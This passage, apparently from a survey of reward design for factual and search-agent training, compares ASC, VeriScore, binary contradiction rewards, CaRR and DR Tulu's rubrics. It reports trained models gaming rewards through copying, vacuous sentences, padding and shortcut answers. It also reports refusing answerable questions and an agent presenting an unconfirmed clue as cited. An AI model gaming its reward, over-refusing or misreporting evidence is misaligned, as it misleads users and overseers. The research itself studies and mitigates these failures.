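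With GRPO and no penalty, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 percent, and the copied share of the text nearly doubled. By the end, 81.0 percent of the answers contained no authored sentence. The answers also shrank from 74 to 14 words, which leaves little room for several answers and probably explains most of the fall in exact match from 45.5 to 27.6 percent. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also increased copying, but its answers stayed longer and exact match fell by less than 4 points.

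Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. After the same training without a penalty, it copied only 4.6 percent of its words, down from 45.5 percent. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned a reward of 99.8 percent, while exact match fell to 0.5 percent.

### Penalties that moved the problem

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the policy's word probabilities drift from the starting model's. It kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying close to the original level, but refusals rose from 6.1 to 14.7 percent. The answers also became shorter, and more of their sentences were vacuous.

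Pham and colleagues then added a penalty on copying itself:

$$R_{\text{penalized}} = R - \lambda\, c(y)$$

Here *c*(*y*) is the share of the answer's words that are copied. They set λ to 0.071, the gap between the support rates of copied and authored sentences on the training questions, so that copying would no longer increase the reward on average. Copying fell to 11.8 percent, but the model now refused to answer 64.5 percent of the questions. Its reward was still 92.0 percent, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals. A typical refusal, "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question," contains no claim about the subject that the checker could reject.

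Many of these refusals were wrong. Across all models and question sets in the study, a judge model found that the passages answered 47.2 percent of the refused questions at least in part. For example, the model declined to explain what Linux is, although one passage described it as an operating system and another explained why it is popular for web hosting.

Another DPO run used training pairs whose two answers contained almost equal amounts of copying, but the trained model's copied share still rose to 44.9 percent.

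### Authored-Sentence Credit

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, whether the sentence is copied or authored. Pham and colleagues calculated that, among the sentences in the untrained models' answers whose probability GRPO would change, it would reinforce 72.0 percent of the copied ones, 58.8 percent of the vacuous ones, and 75.5 percent of the authored ones that were supported and not vacuous.

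Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. With the thresholds they used, the credit for sentence *s* is:

$$r_s = [\,c(y_s) < 0.5\,]\cdot[\,g(y_s,q) < 0.5\,]\cdot\max\!\big(0,\; 1+\log_2 g(y_s,P)\big)$$

The first bracket is the copy test, which gives no credit if half or more of the sentence's words are copied. The second is the vacuity test, in which the checker reads the question *q* instead of the passages. The last factor is the support test, which gives no credit at a support probability of 0.5 or below, 0.49 at 0.7, 0.85 at 0.9 and full credit at 1. The policy therefore gains by writing sentences to which the checker assigns a higher support probability.

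The training program then pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and applies GRPO's advantage formula to the sentences' credits instead of to whole-answer rewards. Suppose a question has two answers, each with three sentences, and the checker gives every verdict with full confidence. The first answer has one copied sentence and two supported authored ones, so its share of supported sentences is 1. The second has two supported authored sentences and an unsupported one, so its share is 2/3.

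| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| First answer, each supported authored sentence | +1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, each supported authored sentence | −1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good ones that the model wrote in its own words. ASC treats the four good sentences alike and discourages the other two. It penalizes accurate copying as strongly as an unsupported claim, so it would be a poor choice for an application that needs quotations.

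Under GRPO, the policy could raise the second answer's reward to 1 by deleting the unsupported sentence. ASC gives the end-of-answer marker an advantage of zero, so it does not directly reward stopping early. The method needs no extra model, but the checker must run a second time on each authored sentence, with the question as evidence.

### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models with three to nine billion parameters and tested them on ASQA, RAGTruth and three question sets left out of training (ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA). Gemma-4-31B, a Google model not used in training, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence.

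Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC reduced the unsupported share of authored sentences by a median of 38 percent relative to the untrained model. The number of supported authored sentences per answer, as counted by a separate checker, rose by 46 percent. The table shows averages over the five question sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The sentence reward also computes an advantage for each sentence, but it credits every supported sentence, including copied and vacuous ones.

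| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty produced the lowest error rate because the model wrote very little. The error rate on sentences the model wrote itself is therefore hard to interpret without a count of how many of them were supported.

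Scoring sentences separately was not enough on its own, because models trained with the sentence reward copied more than they had before training in every combination. Pham and colleagues also found that removing either new test from ASC made the results worse. Without the copy test, the copied share rose to 33.3 percent. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7 to 7.5 percent.

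For the other three models, the sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate than ASC. Pham and colleagues exclude results where the model takes a shortcut, which they define as copying, vacuous sentences or refusals more than 3 percentage points above the untrained model's rate, or answers more than 15 percent shorter. By this rule, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a margin of 10 points instead of 3, it had the lowest in only eight, so its lead on error rate alone depends on treating a modest increase in copying as a failure. ASC's advantage is clearer when the amount of supported writing also counts, because in 19 of the 20 combinations no other method had both a lower error rate and at least as many supported authored sentences.

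Human annotators confirmed that errors fell, but by less than the judge, Gemma, had estimated. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they read one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version. They found 33.2 percent of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8 percent of the ASC model's, a relative fall of 25 percent. Gemma's figures for the same model and questions imply a relative fall of 38 percent.

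Readers of whole answers may hardly notice the difference. Gemma-4-31B and a second judge, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, compared complete answers for how well they would serve a reader. Counting ties as half a win, ASC won 51.0 and 49.1 percent of comparisons with the untrained models, so the judges rated the two about equal. The sentence reward won 49.5 and 48.0 percent, the KL penalty alone about 43 percent, and the copy penalty less than 35 percent. Human annotators preferred ASC in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

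One likely reason is that there were few errors to remove. On ELI5, ASC reduced Qwen3.5-9B's unsupported authored sentences from 0.19 to 0.14 per answer, or about one fewer in every 20 answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, which made more errors, ASC removed about one in every six answers.

### VeriScore as a reward

A reward based on the share of correct claims can still fail when a model answers from memory and has no passages to copy. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) evaluates long answers that mix checkable claims with other text. It extracts the checkable claims and searches the web for evidence for each one.

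Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned it into a reward for Llama-3.1-8B. They first had to speed it up from about two minutes per response to less than five seconds. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims have support, the full reward for a correctly formatted response is:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

The first term is close to the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. For the third, a judge model compares the answer with one from a reference model.

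| Terms used in training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training on the share alone made the claims more accurate, but GPT-4o, which made the comparisons in the last column, judged the answers less useful. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but lowered the preference rate further, because the model included more true statements barely related to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge fixed most of this but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points compared with the share alone.

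### A reward for answers without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed partial credit instead. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the response against eight excerpts from web pages that the researchers collected before training. Because it does not check claims one at a time, training ran two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

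Under a share-based reward, a policy can reduce the penalty for an error by adding true but irrelevant claims. If one of 20 claims is wrong, the reward is 0.950, and adding a correct claim about something else raises it to 0.952. The binary reward stays at 0 however many correct claims the policy adds.

The binary reward also favours shorter answers. Suppose each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of passing. An answer with 20 claims then earns the reward 36 percent of the time, and one with 10 claims earns it 60 percent. The average share of correct claims is 95 percent in both cases.

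Chen, Asai and colleagues trained four- and eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 models using GRPO and a KL penalty. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of incorrect claims in long answers, or the share of incorrect answers to short questions. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare responses to general requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model and reward | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval |
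|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| 8B, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| 8B, binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
| 4B, untrained | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| 4B, VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| 4B, binary | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

On long answers from the larger model, the two rewards reduced hallucination by similar amounts but differed more clearly in their effect on general quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues report a relative drop in AlpacaEval of 1.4 percent with the binary reward and 22.8 percent with VeriScore.

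In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing wrong ones. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know", which always earns a reward of 1. It declined to answer 55.2 percent of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent.

Only the KL penalty, not the reward, keeps the policy from always declining or writing almost nothing. When Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the penalty's strength from 0.003 to 0.001 in one test, the model began to write very short, uninformative answers. In their main run with the larger model, which also used 0.001, the model kept its AlpacaEval score, so the right strength seems to depend on the model.

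Other versions of the reward did worse. Converting VeriScore to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5 still lowered general quality. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction led the model to add irrelevant true statements again. Using a 0 to 10 rating from the same verifier let the model exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Judging the response as a whole and giving no partial credit therefore both seem to matter.

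The comparison with VeriScore is less decisive than it appears in the table. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as a check on claims and do not mention the judge term that prevented irrelevant answers in the earlier study. They also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to general quality, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000.

A later comparison included the detail and relevance terms. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each reward, and the average scores differed by at most 0.7 points for any model. Qwen3-8B scored 65.2 with VeriScore, 65.8 with the binary reward and 65.6 without training. This score combines the share of supported claims with their number, so it gives less credit for dropping doubtful claims than a hallucination rate does. They also based the VeriScore reward on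 this measure, which could favour that reward.

### What each remedy still accepts

ASC and the binary reward address different weaknesses, so each accepts some responses that the other rejects. The table shows how their rules apply to several kinds of text, assuming the checker or verifier makes no mistakes and the rest of the response has no errors.

| Text | Authored-Sentence Credit | Binary reward |
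|---|---|---|
| Sentence copied from a source | No credit | Accepted |
| Close paraphrase of a source | Credit | Accepted |
| Sentence that only restates the question | No credit | Accepted |
| Claim that no source mentions | No credit | Accepted |
| Supported but irrelevant fact | Credit | Accepted |
| "I don't know" | No credit | Accepted |

The binary reward accepts claims that the documents do not mention because the verifier is instructed to penalize only contradictions. An invented detail about an obscure person can pass if no retrieved page covers it. True claims can also pass when the search misses the evidence for them, whereas VeriScore would reject them. Passages copied from the prompt would also receive full reward, although Chen, Asai and colleagues did not test that setting.

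ASC's copy test compares only wording. In the Linux example, the untrained model copied a sentence saying that Linux is "very much like UNIX" and has become popular in recent years. The ASC model changed this to "very similar to UNIX" and kept most of the rest, and the sentence counted as authored. However, the ASC models' authored sentences were typically no closer to the passages than those of the untrained models, and near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations.

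Refusals are a more serious gap in ASC. The untrained models refused 575 questions, 85.4 percent of which the passages did not answer. ASC gave the models no reason to keep refusing, and they answered most of the questions that the untrained models had been right to decline. In 181 comparisons on such questions, the judge generally preferred the refusals, and ASC won only 32.3 percent.

Neither reward checks whether a correct statement helps answer the question. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the ASC model explained the state and federal rules, then added that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and 30 annual ones. The extra sentence met all the conditions for credit because the passage supported it and the model had worded it itself.

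## CaRR: citation rewards for the steps behind a correct answer

Rewards for supported sentences don't measure whether those sentences answer the question. A reward for the final answer does, but a search agent can earn it without establishing the steps that lead to that answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent may use only a few of the question's clues, or may invent something that happens to lead to the right answer. An answer check gives either rollout a reward of 1, the same as a rollout that confirms every clue.

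One example in the CaRR paper shows how an agent can skip most of the clues in a question. The question starts from an organisation that raises money for three health organisations, passes through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway, and finally asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent trained on the final answer alone named the highway and the road and gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but never identified the city, Kingston, Ontario. In its reasoning, it briefly considered Ottawa and St. Paul, then decided that the transfer of the road was the core of the question.

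The shortcut fails when the last clues don't identify the answer by themselves. A question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, describes a spy who helped a journalist research a novel and asks for the journalist's nationality. The same agent could not identify the spy, guessed that the journalist was David Ignatius, and answered "American" instead of the correct "Australian".

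Correct answers often rest on incomplete evidence. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, sampled eight rollouts for each of 320 training questions and measured the share of required facts that each rollout found. The median was 42 percent for correct rollouts and 26 percent for incorrect ones. Some of the missing facts may have come from the model's memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without search tools, answered 44.5 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

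Requesting missing evidence can correct wrong guesses while leaving right ones unchanged. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two language models gave 21 unsupported answers, 11 of them right by accident. When a control program requested the missing evidence, the models corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. The share that were right by accident is little guide to ordinary questions, because the experiment paired each prompt with hidden facts that made the same answer right in one version and wrong in another.

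### Splitting a question into facts

Zhang and colleagues call their reward CaRR, short for citation-aware rubric rewards. It relies on how synthetic training questions are built. To build each question, a program follows links from one entity to another in a database of facts, then replaces the names with vague descriptions. The agent should find each link in the chain.

Before training, a language model splits every question into single facts and gives each unknown entity a label, with E0 for the final answer. Its instructions forbid it to guess who or what the entities are. The resulting list serves as the rubric, the set of criteria for scoring responses to that question. A simplified rubric for the scenic-road question could have seven facts:

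1. E6 raises money for three health organisations, including the hospital E5.
2. E5 moved to the site of a former religious college in the city E4.
3. E4 has famous stone buildings and was once a capital.
4. The public transit of E4 connects to the bus depot E3.
5. E3 gives access to the highway E2.
6. A scenic section of E2 became the separate road E1.
7. Oversight of E1 passed to E0 in the early 1970s.

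A judge model, DeepSeek-v3.2, then reads the agent's final response and records the name it gives for each label. A fact remains eligible only if the response names every entity in it. The names don't have to match the ones used to build the question.

Next, a program extracts the web addresses that the response cites and collects everything the agent retrieved from those pages, including search snippets. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining fact, with the names filled in.

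Finally, the program starts from the answer and follows the supported facts from one shared entity to the next. The rubric score is the number of facts it reaches this way divided by the number of facts in the rubric. The shortcut response named only E0, E1 and E2, so it could earn credit for at most facts 6 and 7, a score of 2/7.

### Safeguards against gaming

The connection test denies an agent credit for facts that aren't connected to its answer. Suppose an agent finds a hospital and a city that fit facts 1 to 3 but never links the city to the highway, so it could have the wrong city. It would score 5/7 without the test but scores 2/7 with it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test, their four-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5 to 15.1 percent. They report that the agent had learned to satisfy isolated facts with unrelated entities.

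However, the test also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes on the score. If a response supports all seven facts but the judge wrongly rejects fact 5, facts 1 to 4 lose their connection to the answer and the score drops from 1 to 2/7. If the judge has an independent 95 percent chance of accepting each supported fact, the expected score is 0.83 with the test and 0.95 without it.

The other safeguard is a limit of 20 cited URLs. Without it, an agent could cite every page it had seen and leave the judge to find the support. The limit is loose, because the trained 30-billion-parameter agent cited only about four pages per response in one analysis. Below the limit, irrelevant citations don't lower the reward, because CaRR has no counterpart to citation precision. The judge also reads all the cited pages together, so a citation attached to the wrong claim can still raise the reward. Invented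 sentences unrelated to the rubric don't lower the reward either, because the judge checks the facts in the question rather than the sentences in the response.

### Adding the rubric score to the answer check

CaRR supplies only the rubric score. The training algorithm, C-GRPO, combines it with an answer check by the same judge model. Let *a* be 1 if the judge accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, let *q* be the rubric score, and let *q* with subscript max be the highest rubric score in the group. The reward is:

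$$R = a\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{q}{q_{\max}}\right)$$

A wrong answer therefore earns 0 however well the agent supported its steps. Rollouts also earn 0 if they have format errors or exceed the limits on length or tool calls. The table gives the rewards and GRPO advantages for three rollouts of the scenic-road question. The last column shows the advantages under the answer check alone.

| Rollout | Connected facts | Reward | Advantage | Answer check alone |
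|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well supported | 6 of 7 | 1.00 | +0.93 | +0.71 |
| Correct, by a shortcut | 2 of 7 | 0.80 | +0.46 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | 3 of 7 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.41 |

The update still reinforces the shortcut here, but only half as strongly as the well-supported rollout. If the group contained only the two correct rollouts, the shortcut's advantage would be −1 and the well-supported rollout's would be +1. The answer check alone would give both an advantage of zero. CaRR therefore provides a training signal on questions the policy always answers correctly, and discourages shortcuts most on those questions.

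In such a group, a weight of 0.1 would produce the same advantages as the weight of 0.3, because GRPO normalises the rewards. The weight matters only when the group also contains rollouts that earn 0.

Dividing by the group's best score makes the rubric reward relative. A correct rollout that supports a single fact earns the full reward of 1 if no other rollout in the group supports more than one.

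*HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for visual information, also gives process credit only to correct answers. It multiplies the answer reward by the process score, so a correct answer with a process score of 0 earns nothing, whereas under CaRR it would earn at least 0.7. HaPRL calls its process judge only for correct answers, but CaRR needs a rubric score for every rollout because its formula uses the maximum score in the group, including rollouts with wrong answers.

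When Zhang and colleagues also gave rubric credit to wrong answers, the smaller model's BrowseComp score fell from 14.1 percent before reinforcement learning to 13.3 percent after it. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one is correct and earns 1, two are wrong but earn 0.3 for their rubric scores, and five run too long and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.2, so the update reinforces both wrong answers. Such groups are common early in training.

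A well-organised search can end in a wrong answer. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes an agent that linked a question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic without evidence, and kept that link after retrieving facts that contradicted the clues. Its rollout still scored highly on a measure of how coherently the searches led to the answer. Unlike CaRR, that measure did not require support for each fact.

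### Results at four and 30 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 832 successful rollouts from a larger model, GLM-4.6. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions from DeepDive, a synthetic dataset, using eight rollouts per question and a limit of 64,000 tokens per rollout. They tested the models at this limit and at 128,000 tokens, with GPT-5-Chat judging the answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on BrowseComp at both limits and on three other search benchmarks at the higher one.

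| Model and reward | BrowseComp, 64k | BrowseComp, 128k | BrowseComp-ZH, 128k | xbench-DeepSearch, 128k | GAIA, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| 4B, answer only | 12.9 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B, CaRR | 13.9 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B, answer only | 16.0 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
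| 30B, CaRR | 17.9 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

With the longer limit, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 20.5 percent on BrowseComp before reinforcement learning, 18.9 percent after training on the answer alone, and 24.8 percent after training with CaRR. The 1.6-point drop after answer-only training could be chance. The difference in how much the models gained from extra room to search is clearer. Doubling the limit raised the answer-trained model's score by 2.9 points, compared with 8.3 points for the model before reinforcement learning and 6.9 for the CaRR model.

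The agents' tool use fits this pattern. Under both rewards, the number of tool calls fell at first as the models learned to stay within the length limit. With the answer reward, it then rose slightly before falling again, while with CaRR it kept rising. Luo and colleagues also saw tool calls fall sharply when they trained a four-billion-parameter agent with a reward for the answer alone.

Zhang and colleagues also counted connected facts on BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger model had solved within the shorter limit. These questions had 10.1 facts on average. The model connected 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on the answer alone and 5.2 after training with CaRR. CaRR rewards this count directly, so some increase is unsurprising. Even after CaRR training, about half of the facts had no supported link to the answer.

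The smaller model's accuracy depended heavily on the weight of the rubric score. Averaged over the four benchmarks at the longer limit, accuracy was 28.7 percent at a weight of 0, 30.8 at 0.1, 36.6 at 0.3 and 32.4 at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high weight distracts the model from finding the right answer. Their main results use the weight that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates CaRR's scores somewhat.

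Luo and colleagues later found smaller gains when they trained the same two Qwen3 models with different questions and another judge, Qwen-Flash. On BrowseComp, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 10.3 percent with the answer reward and only 10.4 with CaRR, while the smaller model scored 6.7 and 7.0. CaRR raised the larger model's GAIA score from 42.7 to 47.3 percent but lowered its score on a newer version of xbench-DeepSearch from 20.1 to 17.6. Averaged over five benchmarks, CaRR led by 1.8 points for the larger model and 1.3 for the smaller one, compared with 6.0 and 8.0 points over four benchmarks in the original study.

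Luo and colleagues tested CaRR as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Their agents also started out much weaker at BrowseComp (9.3 percent for the larger model), which left fewer correct rollouts to rank with the rubric. Either difference could explain the smaller gain.

They also criticise CaRR for still giving the whole rollout one score, which useless searches share. Their alternative adds credit for the step where each required fact first appears in the retrieved text. It beat CaRR on all five benchmarks at both model sizes, by an average of 1.8 points for the larger model. *STAMP* (2026) likewise traces each supporting document to the action that first exposed it, and changes the strength of the update at that step without changing how whole rollouts are ranked.

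### Transfer to research reports

Although the training questions all had short answers, the models also improved at writing long reports. On DeepResearch Bench, which sets doctoral-level research tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the reports against the benchmark's rubrics. The larger model scored 37.5 before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after training with a reward for the answer alone and 42.0 after training with CaRR. The smaller model scored 33.8, 34.8 and 37.5 at the same stages.

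CaRR raised the larger model's scores over the answer reward most on insight (up 4.2 points) and comprehensiveness (up 3.7). The other two dimensions were readability and how well the report followed instructions. None of the four directly measures whether the cited pages support the report's claims, so the results don't show that the model's fact-checking carried over to long reports.

### Limits of the reward

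The answer check still decides whether a rollout earns anything, and the judge's prompt tells it not to argue for any answer other than the reference. The rubric doesn't require names to match the original ones. If a vague question has a second valid answer, reached through different entities, a response that gives it could therefore satisfy the entire rubric and still earn 0. The perfect rubric score would be a reason to suspect that the reference list is incomplete, but C-GRPO uses that score only to set the group's maximum, which can lower the rewards of the accepted answers.

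CaRR also provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails the check, because all the rewards are 0. E-GRPO, another of Zhang and colleagues' baselines, instead gives wrong answers partial credit for finding the right entities.

A judge model decides every step except the connection test. Zhang and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on ten rollouts and agreed with 97.7 percent of 128 decisions about names and 95.1 percent of 164 decisions about support. The rollouts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether the policy later learned to exploit the judge. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many of the judge's errors were wrong acceptances.

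An agent rewarded for confirming every clue may accept a loose match. After CaRR training, the larger model correctly answered the question about the spy and the journalist. According to one clue, the spy's husband had blown his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. In the model's source, an old acquaintance had recognised him. The model noticed the mismatch, reasoned "but we can cite that", and presented the clue as confirmed. Zhang and colleagues describe this response as a complete solution.

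The method also depends on questions that contain the intermediate steps. "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?" yields a single fact, so the rubric can check only whether a cited page supports the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work directly for open-ended questions. Some requirements of a good answer to these questions do not appear in the question, so the rubric has to draw on another source.

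## Rubric rewards for open-ended answers

For an open-ended question, such as a request for a research report, a rubric replaces the reference answer with a list of weighted criteria. A judge model checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of the results. The criteria can cover anything a good answer should include or avoid, unlike those in CaRR.

Let *w* with subscript *k* be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *g* with subscript *k* be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A common form of the reward is:

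$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes a mistake, and a response that contains the mistake loses points. The reward is at most 1 and can fall below 0 if a response contains enough mistakes.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) lists three criteria for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. The table adds a fourth, with a negative weight, and applies all four to three invented answers.

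| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Mistaken answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7 | +10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions | +9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes that a pH value needs a temperature beside it | +4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claims that hot water is acidic because its pH is below 7 | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
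| Reward | | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1 |

The padded answer makes the three points in three sentences, then adds nine more about soil and swimming pools. No criterion covers the extra text, so the answer still earns the full reward. If these three answers form a group, GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of +0.95 and the short one +0.43. With so few criteria, many responses also get the same score.

### Finding the criteria

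One early approach kept the reference answer but made it a list. In *O²-Searcher*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter search agent on 1,200 questions with short answers and 240 open-ended ones. Short answers earned a reward if they exactly matched the reference. For open-ended questions, the agent wrote a list of findings, which a program compared with a reference list. The program represented the meaning of each finding as a vector, paired similar findings from the two lists one to one, and discarded pairs below a similarity threshold. It used the remaining pairs to calculate an F1 score, as in A²Search. Smaller rewards encouraged varied search queries and well-formed lists without repetition.

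On 60 open-ended test questions, the agent reached an F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the best of four general-purpose models that Mei and colleagues prompted to do the same task. When a language model compared the lists instead, the agent's relative lead was much smaller, at 0.44 to 0.35. Training on the first measure may have exaggerated the agent's advantage on it.

In *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) turn each fact that a good answer needs, called a nugget, into a rubric criterion. A question with a short answer therefore has a one-item rubric. For a question that needs a longer answer, their program retrieves passages and has a language model rewrite the question using details from each passage. It repeats the search with the new questions until it finds no new passages or questions. The language model then extracts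 facts from the passages, discards those unrelated to the original question, merges duplicates and marks each remaining fact as vital or merely useful.

Checking a long answer against many nuggets takes a lot of compute with a large judge, so Ma and colleagues trained Search-Gen-V, a four-billion-parameter verifier, to reproduce the verdicts of a much larger model. They report that it performs comparably to a model with more than 200 billion parameters. Search-Gen-V processes an answer one paragraph at a time and labels each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. Each nugget keeps its best label from any paragraph, so an answer that states a fact in one paragraph and contradicts it in another can still get full credit for that fact.

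In *QuRL*, Wei, Zong and colleagues (2026) use web pages to build a separate rubric for each question. The criteria cover writing style as well as facts. Training with GRPO on these rubrics raised the score on their benchmark by a total of 17.0 points.

### How DR Tulu revises its rubrics

A language model that writes a rubric without searching can use only what it learned in training, so the rubric may omit recent evidence or miss subtle errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rubrics written without reference answers led to a score of 32.0 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them. A fixed rubric also can't cover every shortcut a policy finds during training.

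In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems. DR Tulu-8B, first released in November 2025, is an agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. To build it, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 16,000 examples generated with GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 open-ended questions.

About 4,000 of these questions came with rubrics. For each of the others, the program searched the web before training and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote an initial rubric. These initial criteria stayed in use throughout training. At each training step, the program then revised the rest of the rubric:

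1. The policy writes several reports on the same question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results behind them and the current rubric, and proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that a report found and the rubric lacks. Negative ones penalize bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to raise citation precision.
3. GPT-4.1-mini gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.
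4. The program deletes added criteria on which every report got the same score. It ranks the others by how much the scores vary and keeps only the top ones.

GPT-4.1 therefore has information that the policy lacked when it wrote any one report. It can compare several attempts and use facts that only one of them found.

The last step matters because a criterion that gives every response the same score contributes nothing to a GRPO update. *QUBRIC* (2026) gives an example about testosterone. One rubric required a particular figure from a 2018 guideline, and all four responses failed that criterion. None of the rubric's six criteria separated the responses. With a different rewrite of the question, 10 of 13 criteria separated them. One required the answer to mention ruling out natural causes of high testosterone, which two of the four responses did.

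Deleting a criterion that every report meets reduces the amount of grading, but the policy could later stop meeting that criterion without a penalty, unless GPT-4.1 adds it again.

Citations enter DR Tulu's reward separately. Alongside the rubric score, the policy earns smaller rewards for correct formatting, for searching and for citations that support relevant claims. The citation reward was active only for the first 650 steps of the main run. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, use a similar mixture and give its weights:

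$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citation}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

### Results of training with changing rubrics

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks that require long answers. All four use rubrics that people wrote or checked. One, SQAv2, contains questions about scientific literature, and another, ResearchQA, covers academic questions from many fields.

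| Model | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 |

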